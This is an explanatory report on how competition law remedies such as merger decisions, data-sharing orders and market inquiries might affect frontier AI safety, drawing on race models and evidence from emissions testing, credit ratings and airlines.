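# Competition law remedies and their effects on frontier AI safety and access

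## Competition remedies and the parts of AI safety they can reach

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops firms from avoiding competition by buying competitors, shutting them out of a market or agreeing with them not to compete. Public bodies called competition authorities enforce it. In the United States these are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, in the European Union mainly the European Commission, and in the United Kingdom the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A remedy is a measure that a court or authority orders, or accepts as a promise, to cure or prevent harm to competition, such as the sale of a business or a duty to share data with rivals.

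AI safety deals with the serious harms that AI systems might cause if people misuse them, if they fail, or if they pursue goals their makers did not intend. No legislature wrote competition law with those harms in mind, but its remedies can still affect them by changing who supplies the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), who can access the models, and how far the labs' rivals are behind them.

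### The AI supply chain

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT, an application, for a joke. When they wrote, ChatGPT used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

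The model layer also includes the ways people get access to models. Some developers put their models on a model hub, a site where others can download a model and its weights (the numbers set during training). Others keep the weights private and offer an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive answers. Safety researchers who have the weights can inspect the model's internals and alter it, while those with only API access can question it and study its answers. Distribution, the last part of the chain, consists of the phones, browsers, office programs and messaging services through which people encounter AI products.

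Competition looks stronger among model developers than among suppliers of chips and cloud computing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips behind most large models, and the three major cloud providers had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, up from two three years earlier, and they tend to hold that position for only a few months.

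Several of the largest firms work at more than one level. Google runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Search and Gmail. Microsoft has Azure, the Copilot assistant inside Office and a partnership with OpenAI. Meta trains models and places its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Nvidia has a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a widely used model hub. Labs that own no cloud have formed lab–cloud partnerships, in which a cloud provider gives money and computing power in return for equity, revenue, technology or exclusivity.

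In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi compare the AI supply chain with a competitive ideal in which every layer has several rivals and no firm works in more than one layer. Few industries meet this ideal, and a firm that owns several layers may well be cheaper or faster as a result. But it can also withhold supplies from rivals that have to buy from it, or overcharge them.

### Four bodies of law

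Merger control is the review of deals that change who controls or influences a business. Authorities usually review a deal before it closes, and they can clear it, clear it with conditions or try to block it. In the Hugging Face case, Bologa writes, the US Department of Justice is asking whether Nvidia might restrict a channel through which developers get open models, or tie those developers to its own chips and software. An authority can review a deal only if it has jurisdiction. The European Commission normally has jurisdiction only where at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million.

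The rules on abuse of dominance, or monopolisation in American usage, apply to one powerful firm acting alone. They prohibit the firm from using its size to exclude rivals, though size itself is lawful. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority opened a case against Meta for building its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp without letting users remove it. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists what the authority has to prove in such a "tying" case: that the messaging service and the assistant are distinct products, that Meta is dominant in messaging, that users have no genuine way to get WhatsApp without the assistant, and that the arrangement is capable of shutting rivals out.

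Whether a safety agreement between competing AI labs survives antitrust review may depend a good deal on its form. Courts are hardest on "naked" agreements, which do nothing except restrict competition, as price-fixing does. They examine other joint work, such as writing a technical standard, more fully under what US lawyers call the rule of reason, asking whether the parties have market power and whether their agreement really limits competition on price or quality. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) thinks a bare pact between labs to hold back innovation is unlikely to work, and he has more hope for a properly constructed standard-setting body.

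Standing rules for large platforms apply without proof of harm. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission has designated for a named platform service such as a search engine or an operating system. The UK has a comparable regime for firms that the CMA finds to have "strategic market status". Lawmakers designed the DMA before AI assistants became widespread, and it fits them awkwardly. ICLE explains that an AI feature inside a designated service is subject to that service's duties, but a standalone chatbot may fall outside the Act, however many people use it, because it doesn't clearly match any service on the Act's list.

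Remedies under any of these laws are either structural or behavioural. A structural remedy changes who owns what, such as an order for Nvidia to sell Hugging Face. A behavioural remedy changes how a firm acts. Nvidia's pledge to keep Hugging Face open and neutral between hardware makers would become a behavioural remedy if an authority made it binding. The two behavioural remedies that matter most for AI are access obligations, which require a firm to supply data, a service or a distribution channel to others on set terms, and interoperability mandates, which require a firm to let other firms' products work with its own system.

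The choice between a sale and a behavioural order affects safety. A sale needs little supervision afterwards but is very hard to undo. A behavioural order needs years of supervision, but its drafters can include conditions and exceptions, such as who may receive the data, what security they must have, and who counts as a user. Safety specialists are most likely to influence the remedy through these clauses.

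### Three outcomes to follow

"Safety" is too loose a word to test a remedy against. Three narrower outcomes are easier to observe.

Evaluator access is the ability of people outside a lab to test its models, including how deeply and how early they can do so. Some of this access depends on the labs' own promises. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match a commitment on evaluators that Anthropic had made (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). An access obligation could make some of this access a legal requirement, depending on its wording. If an authority ordered a lab to offer its model to outsiders on equal terms, testers could rely on an order that covered "any organisation" but not on one that covered "competing providers". Those involved in the proceedings would probably not notice the difference.

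A lab's safety investment is the money, staff and computing power it commits, and the delay it accepts, to reduce risk. An order that ends a cloud provider's exclusive right to supply a lab could raise or lower that investment. The lab might buy computing power more cheaply and have more of it for safety work. Or the provider might lose interest in funding the lab, and the safety teams would compete for a smaller budget.

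Race dynamics are the way rivals' progress affects a lab's choice between speed and caution. An order that makes a dominant search company share data with AI developers brings more of them closer to the frontier, which may leave each lab less time to test before release. Enforcement can also affect the race by barring labs from agreeing to slow down together. Constantin reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a US antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate. Critics replied that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

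### A mandate to protect competition

A competition authority can impose a remedy only if it finds harm to competition or a breach of a platform duty, and the remedy must address that problem. It therefore cannot order a lab to test a model simply because the model is dangerous. A safety condition unrelated to the competition problem would be vulnerable on appeal. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in a March 2026 speech, published in extract by the European Commission, that enforcement can complement political priorities, but "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs".

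*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, July 2024) is the clearest shared account of what the authorities want from AI markets. In it, the heads of the four main agencies named three risks. A few companies might control the key inputs (chips, computing power, data and expertise). Large digital firms might extend their existing power into AI, for instance through their control of distribution. And major firms might use partnerships and investments to co-opt newcomers that threatened them.

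The agencies set three principles to address these concerns. Fair dealing means that firms with market power should not use exclusionary tactics. Interoperability means that AI products and their inputs should work with one another as far as possible. Choice means that customers should have real alternatives, and to protect it the agencies promised to examine investments that firms might be using to avoid merger review.

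The statement does not mention catastrophic misuse, loss of control or the testing of models. It mentions security once as something consumers lose when firms misuse their data, and once as a likely excuse, where the agencies say that any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security "will be closely scrutinized". That sentence matters to anyone who plans to oppose an access order on safety grounds. The statement is not binding, since each agency kept its own powers and independence, and three of its four signatories, Margrethe Vestager, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, have since left office. It still shows how enforcers approached the subject, and that approach follows more from their statutes than from their personal views.

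### How safety still enters a case

Competition law can treat safety as a dimension of quality. If customers choose between AI models partly on how reliable or secure they are, a merger or exclusive deal that weakens rivalry on those qualities harms competition in the ordinary legal sense. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, came close to this argument when she called competition the best way to counter ideological bias in AI models. Narechania and Sitaraman suspect that bias and poor privacy are partly products of market structure. Business customers seem to care about some of these qualities, since the OECD expects concerns about cybersecurity and safety to become a growing barrier to adoption.

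The argument is weaker for harms that fall on people other than the customer. A company that buys a model is harmed if the model leaks its files, and can switch suppliers, but it isn't particularly affected if a stranger uses the same model to design a biological weapon. Stucke and Ezrachi mention that danger among others and remark that such risks "extend far beyond antitrust". Competing for customers gives a lab little reason to spend money on protecting anyone else, and an authority that treats safety as a part of quality will mostly notice the kinds of safety that buyers can see. Even for those kinds, competition law may not be the most direct tool. The Italian authority used consumer law when it obtained commitments from DeepSeek, Mistral AI and NOVA AI in April 2026 to be more open about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to Linklaters' *Antitrust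 enforcement in the age of AI*.

A defendant may also offer safety as a justification. For example, a lab that gives its most capable model only to a few chosen partners may call this a cautious release. The OECD lists selective access to the best models among the ways of foreclosing competitors, because it can favour large incumbents in cloud services, cybersecurity or finance. Both descriptions can be true of the same decision, so the authority has to ask for evidence on what the danger is, whether the restriction reduces it, and whether a less exclusive arrangement would work as well. The lab's case will be much stronger if it recorded its reasons before the complaint.

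In most cases, effects on safety will probably be side effects that no party raises. The Hugging Face review, for example, concerns chips and distribution, but its result could change how easily researchers can get open models to study. No one in such a case has a duty to raise that effect, so a safety organisation that wants the authority to consider it has to present it as evidence about competition, or at least about how the proposed remedy would work in practice.

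### Acting early or waiting

How much of this happens depends on whether authorities intervene at all in AI markets that are still forming. Bologa divides the participants into hawks and doves.

The hawks' case rests on what happened with search engines and social networks. Officials admitted to Stucke and Ezrachi that their agencies had missed or underrated the forces that let a few firms take most of those markets, and Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that it is far easier to keep a market contestable than to make it contestable again. Narechania and Sitaraman reject the claim that AI moves too fast to regulate. They argue that models change every few months but the supply chain beneath them is fairly stable, so many of the harms can already be identified, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves politically and economically. They therefore prefer rules set in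 advance, such as duties not to discriminate and bans on owning neighbouring layers of the supply chain, to lawsuits after the fact. Ribera made a similar argument for the DMA in September 2026, saying that traditional enforcement had sometimes come late in digital markets.

Commentators who are more wary of intervention consider the same industry competitive. In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (2025), Meyers, a competition lawyer, and Bourreau, an economist, argue that the problems authorities have identified concern how the market could develop, not conduct that has already occurred. They would have authorities watch exclusivity clauses and refusals to supply data or chips, but judge each on its merits. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project, alongside French and Belgian regulators; none is responsible for its contents. ICLE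 stresses in its paper that a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to one person because others use it, so a single company is less likely to dominate the market. On this view, the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google and Meta shows that the incumbents' advantages were not decisive.

The OECD's figures on models support the doves, while its figures on chips and cloud support the hawks. The two camps disagree mainly about whether market power in chips and cloud will extend to the layers above. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, which could be evidence of competition for an open market or of a barrier that will keep newcomers out. At a G7 summit in October 2024, competition authorities called for timely intervention while AI was in its infancy, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition guiding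 principles*, but by July 2025 Meyers and Bourreau thought the authorities were less worried than they had been a year or two earlier. The G7 nevertheless held a competition summit on the key inputs to AI in Paris on 4 December 2026, as the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced.

Competition authorities can act without imposing a general rule or waiting for a long investigation to finish. They can use interim measures, which are temporary orders that keep a market open while the investigation continues. The Italian authority did this after Meta changed its business terms in October 2025 to keep providers whose main product is an AI assistant off WhatsApp's business service. Such an order addresses conduct that has already occurred, and the authority can lift it if the case fails.

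## Predicting whether more competition would raise or lower safety

The best-known argument that competition makes AI more dangerous is that a lab that fears losing will skip precautions to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a short mathematical model. The model is useful for judging remedies because its results depend on three things a remedy can change: the number of competitors, the differences in their ability, and how much each minds losing.

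### The race model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

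Carelessness can add at most 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with carelessness. If μ is 10, ability decides most races and a team gains very little by neglecting safety. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions will beat any team that takes all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then chooses the same safety level s and has a 1/n chance of winning.

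Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each race that it now wins instead of losing brings it s × e. Its expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ. The cost comes in the races it would have won anyway, a fraction 1/n of the total, where a disaster is now more likely by ε. Its expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

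s × e/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(n × e)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(n × e)), which is the formula in the paper.

Under these assumptions, the number of teams doesn't change how much a team gains from being slightly careless. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, but they also bring the leaders closer together, and the two effects cancel. Extra rivals do reduce the expected harm to a team from its own carelessness, because the team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from having made its own win dangerous.

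### Remedies in the model

If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formula gives s = 1 (complete safety) with two teams and s = 0.5 (an even chance of disaster) with four. These values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured μ or e for real labs. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss antitrust, but it is fairly easy to match the remedies to their model.

If an authority clears a merger between two of the four labs, n falls to three and s rises to 0.67. If it blocks the merger, s stays at 0.5. An order to split a lab in two would raise n and lower s.

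Ordering a dominant firm to share its data with its rivals narrows the differences between labs. If the order halves μ among four labs, s falls to 0.25. A weak lab then has a real chance of getting ahead, and the quickest way to do so is to be less careful.

If each of the four labs owns part of the others, each loses less when another wins, which lowers e. Halving e to 0.25 restores s = 1, and an authority that forces the labs to sell those stakes returns s to 0.5. Real stakes are usually lopsided. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) records that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has invested in Anthropic. That gives Google a share in Anthropic's success but not the reverse, so it lowers e only for Google.

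Competition authorities normally block mergers, unwind shareholdings and help weaker firms catch up, and in this model most of that is dangerous. The exception is a remedy that leaves μ at or above n × e, because safety then stays at 1. If e were 0.2, a fifth lab could join the four without reducing safety.

How much a remedy matters also depends on what the labs know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. In the second, every team knows every team's capability. The strongest always wins and takes just enough risk to keep the second-strongest from overtaking it, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, also capped at 1. The table shows the probability of disaster that the paper's formulas give for the same examples.

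| Market | Action by the authority | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | Every lab knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Three labs | Clears a merger | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Four labs, μ = 0.5 | Orders data sharing | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Four labs, e = 0.25 | Allows cross-shareholdings | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The four outcomes rank in the same order in every column. The merger lowers the risk by 17 percentage points in the first column, where labs know nothing about their own strength, but only by about 5 and 8 points in the others, where they know something about it. Shareholdings eliminate the risk only in the first column.

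In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first column was close to reality, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. The last column now looks more realistic. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe a public leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. In November 2024 the best model beat the one from the fourth-ranked lab only 57.7 per cent of the time, and OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place. Labs cannot see their rivals' unreleased models, but they have a good idea of who is ahead and by how little. The third case is dangerous when the lead is small. With e = 0.5, for example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2.

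Two results in the paper complicate this reading. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. If a data-sharing order halved e as well as μ, the two changes would cancel in the first column and s would remain at 0.5. Such a fall in enmity seems plausible after a voluntary exchange between partners, but less so after an order that one of them fought in court.

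### What the race model omits

The labs in the model gain only by finishing first, and they have no customers who might refuse an unsafe product. If buyers do care about safety, some precautions raise a lab's score instead of lowering it, and more competition could make labs more careful.

The model also omits liability. The team that causes a disaster loses its prize but pays nobody. If the equations are changed so that this team must also pay half the value of the prize, equilibrium safety among four teams rises from 0.5 to about 0.88.

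Regulation could matter even more. If the law required a safety level of 0.8 and someone enforced it, all four labs would choose 0.8, and neither the merger nor the data-sharing order would change that. The race model describes what labs do when nothing else constrains them, so an official who uses it should first ask which safeguards the law already requires.

The last omission biases the model in favour of concentration. A single team has no rival to fear, so safety in the model is complete, and the model includes no harm from the monopoly itself. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI systems come to do most cognitive work, a concentrated market would give the firms in control an "unprecedented accumulation of power", political as well as economic. Someone who worries about that would not consider a monopoly safe, even if the monopolist were careful.

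### Cheaper computing power

Safety also costs money, and several remedies change the price of what labs buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all labs. Two equations describe what it gets for its money:

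performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents β and α set how fast performance and safety grow with computing power. The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so it can be greater than 1. The important term is θ, the "safety tax". The higher θ is, the harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

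Whether cheaper computing power makes the outcome safer depends on these exponents. If a lab doubles its spending on both purposes, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α, β and θ are all 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent. If θ is 2 instead, they worsen by 29 per cent. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

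An order that lowers a lab's costs by ending a cloud provider's exclusive right to supply it could therefore either raise or lower safety. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite one encouraging result from 2022, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but those models were far weaker than today's and the harms studied were milder.

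Partnerships between labs and cloud providers often give one lab a better price than its rivals get. Jensen and colleagues mention OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft as an example. They find that a large enough discount for a single lab pushes the probability of a safe outcome towards 1, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and the favoured lab can afford to spend on safety. A small discount can reduce safety, since it intensifies the race without putting one lab decisively ahead. If an authority reduces a very large discount but doesn't end it, the outcome might therefore be less safe than if it had left the discount alone or removed it entirely. The finding assumes that labs want performance only in order to win. A lab that wants powerful AI soon for its own sake would not slow down just because its rivals had fallen behind.

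The effect on safety also depends on which lab gets help. When the safety tax is high, helping the stronger lab is safer than helping the weaker one catch up, and at the highest values tested, helping neither was safest. When the tax is low and any lab can cause a disaster, helping the weaker lab is safer.

Labs with a reputation for caution may tell an authority that weakening their partnerships would make AI less safe. Jensen and colleagues give this argument only limited support. If one lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and only the winner can cause a disaster, then subsidising the worried lab is the safer choice. If the labs differ only slightly in how hard they think safety is, subsidising the more worried lab often makes matters worse, because the other lab cuts corners to keep up.

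Jensen and colleagues solved their model by computer for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held in all of them, but they did not prove these results. Their model also assumes that no lab can enter or leave the market, although many competition remedies are meant to encourage entry.

### Natural monopoly and safety standards

Competition from new entrants may not last in any case. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs very little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm or a handful can supply everyone more cheaply than many could. Head starts and the scarcity of data, chips and skilled people also favour concentration.

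Both intense competition and monopoly may be bad for safety. A crowded market encourages haste and is harder for a regulator to monitor. But a monopolist can spend its large profits on building more powerful models sooner, and has more money for lobbying against safety rules. If much of the economy depends on one model, a single flaw in it can also cause failures in many industries at once.

Vipra and Korinek therefore propose two policies together. Competition authorities would keep the market contestable, meaning that a new firm could still enter and displace the leader. Regulators would hold the leading developers to standards for safety, reliability and access, much as they do with electricity companies. The standards are essential because a monopolist in a contestable market is still racing against potential entrants. They depend on a legislature or another regulator, and without them,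 opening the market may just bring back the race.

The market has so far moved away from monopoly. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, the cost of generating a given amount of text with OpenAI's models had fallen by 92 per cent, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD counted eight developers at the frontier in 2026, so the trend does not appear to have reversed. Korinek and Vipra still expect economies of scale to favour concentration, but in their 2024 paper they put more weight on the danger of competition. They wrote that efforts to increase competition "may squarely collide" with safety regulation, and that if AI came to pose serious risks, competition might have to give way.

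### Evidence from garages and rating agencies

None of these models rests on observed behaviour. Researchers have been able to measure changes in competition in other industries, and the closest parallel to the race to the bottom comes from vehicle inspection. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages have to compete for customers in other ways. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each garage, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

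Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points before these adjustments and by about 0.09 after them. Because only 7 per cent of cars fail, one more competitor means that about one in every hundred cars that ought to fail passes instead. The effect continued up to about the sixth competitor, though each one added less than the one before.

Bennett and colleagues checked in several ways that competition was the cause. Some facilities test only vehicles from a fleet, such as a police department's, and cannot lose customers to a neighbour. Having more garages nearby did not make these facilities more lenient. Competition also had a stronger effect on cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to fake under the testing rules. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, which weakens the case for expecting entrants to raise standards.

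Credit ratings are a second case. Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds, and investors use the ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

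Where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well. Companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" where competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, and that competition reduces those profits.

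Fitch might simply have grown in industries where companies were harder to rate. Becker and Milbourn tested this and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. They also repeated the analysis using only the growth predicted by Fitch's market shares in 1995. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The claim that competition inflated ratings is therefore disputed, and the emissions study is stronger evidence than the ratings study.

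Both cases may apply better to the firms that test AI models than to the labs that build them. A lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in the same position as a driver who picks a garage or a company that picks a rating agency. Adding evaluators to such a market could make testing more lenient, and would be safer if someone other than the lab chose which one to use.

### Airlines and workplace injuries

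Financial health seems to affect airline safety, even though airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their own customers and destroy their own aircraft. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profit margins in the previous year. Lower profits went with more accidents, especially at smaller carriers. Economic theory offers several possible reasons. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance or training, and one close to bankruptcy has little left to lose.

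The United States removed most economic controls on its airlines in 1978. If competition lowers profits and low profits cause accidents, this should have made flying more dangerous. Rose says her result is not an argument for or against deregulation. In another calculation, reported in a Cato Institute article on the airline safety debate, she projected the accident trend from 1955 to 1977 forward and found that actual accident rates between 1978 and 1986 were close to the projection or slightly below it. The economist who wrote the article had also looked for harm from deregulation, with a colleague, and found none.

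Throughout this period the Federal Aviation Administration kept setting and enforcing safety rules. Airlines competed on fares and routes while having to meet a legal minimum for safety, which is roughly the combination Vipra and Korinek want for AI. The airline record shows that an industry can become more competitive without becoming less safe, though it doesn't prove that the legal minimum prevented additional accidents.

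Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated link between profits and safety than Rose's did. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An airline's likelihood of an accident was 7 per cent lower for each 10 per cent by which it missed or exceeded its profit goal. The riskiest airlines were those close to their target, where a small saving on safety could determine whether they met it. A lab trying to meet a revenue forecast before a share sale might be in a similar position.

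There is also evidence that competition can make firms safer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. The researchers conclude that competition deters misconduct. However, workers and managers know about injuries on their own premises, and injuries cost the firm money, so the firm already has reason to prevent them.

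### Evidence from AI labs

Direct evidence about AI labs is much thinner. Their own safety policies are the plainest sign that they watch each other's precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, and the April 2025 version says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, in which case it would press the US government to regulate. Labs revise these policies often, so the versions now in force may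 differ.

In the race model, safety declines as the number of competitors grows, but under these clauses it depends on the least careful competitor. A single reckless rival could trigger OpenAI's clause, however cautious the others were. For an authority considering an order to help new firms reach the frontier, how careful the likely entrants are may therefore matter more than how many there are. These clauses show only what labs have reserved the right to do, and aren't evidence that competition has already weakened any lab's safeguards.

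Figures on safety spending would be better evidence, but outsiders have very little data. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumed that a frontier lab uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety research. Accounts published by one frontier lab in 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes both capability and safety research, so it does not show how much went to safety.

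AI labs' pledges on safety spending are easier to find than records of what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Some researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. An official can't learn from either figure what a lab spends now, or whether it spends less when a rival catches up. Even with full access to the accounts, people could still disagree about what counts as safety spending, because safety research can also make models more capable.

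The missing figure could matter a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a lab that carries on at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving more computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that to 51 per cent. These probabilities are based on judgments about risk, not data, but they show why a remedy that changed a lab's safety budget by a few percentage points would deserve attention.

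### Applying the models and the evidence

The models and the evidence agree most closely when customers benefit from leniency and other people bear the harm, as when drivers wanted to pass emissions tests and their neighbours breathed the fumes. Safeguards against misuse fit this pattern, since most buyers find an AI model more convenient if it refuses fewer requests. Delays for testing before release also fit. In both cases, officials should expect more competition to reduce safety unless a regulator prevents it.

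Their predictions differ when the harm falls on the firm or its customers. The race model predicts more crashes after airline deregulation and more injuries in competitive industries, but the studies found neither. More competition might well improve the kinds of safety that buyers can see while weakening protection against misuse, so a single prediction about "safety" is likely to be wrong for one of them.

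A data-sharing order is the remedy most clearly predicted to lower safety. It narrows the gaps between labs, which lowers safety in every version of the race model in the table. It also brings in new labs, and among the New York garages, new entrants were the most lenient. The case for attaching safety conditions is therefore strongest for this remedy.

A merger between two labs is harder to judge. In most versions of the race model it improves safety, and Rose's findings suggest that it may improve safety slightly more if it raises profits. But the merged lab could spend those profits on faster development, and its power would itself become more dangerous as it grew. With eight developers at the frontier, losing one would also change the race less than it did in the example with four. An authority would have a weak basis for approving an anticompetitive merger on safety grounds.

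The effect of loosening a lab–cloud partnership depends mostly on how large a discount the lab receives, how thin its margins are and whether its safety teams have a protected share of the computing power. Very little of this information is public, so an authority will usually have to use its legal powers to obtain the companies' contracts and internal budgets that would settle the question.

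## Using a competition inquiry to find out how labs and clouds are tied

A competition authority can demand a company's contracts without first accusing it of wrongdoing. It does this through a market inquiry, a study of how an industry works that may lead to a case, a new rule or only a report. In the United States, section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act gives the FTC this power. In January 2024 the FTC used it to study the three largest partnerships between frontier labs and cloud providers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic.

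### Who has to answer

Section 6(b) lets the FTC require a company to answer written questions about its business, its management and its relations with other companies. The power covers most businesses, but not banks, common carriers such as telephone companies, or genuine non-profit organisations. The FTC could therefore invite a charity that tests AI models to give evidence, but probably couldn't order it to.

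The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) went to all five companies and gave each 45 days to respond. A company official had to swear to the answers and explain any that were incomplete. Companies had to hand over documents without redactions unless they claimed legal privilege, and had to list everything they withheld as privileged. Several requests covered documents written by or for "senior management", which the FTC defined to include the most senior people responsible for product deployment and for security. Those people are likely to know why a lab released a model early or late. The FTC told companies not to collect information from separately incorporated affiliates, so an authority studying a lab with several legal entities should address an order to each of them.

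Courts give the FTC considerable freedom to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned an order for special reports, the Supreme Court held that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The European Commission can make similar demands in a sector inquiry, and can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its turnover for a misleading answer. The UK's CMA can compel evidence once it has formally opened a market study.

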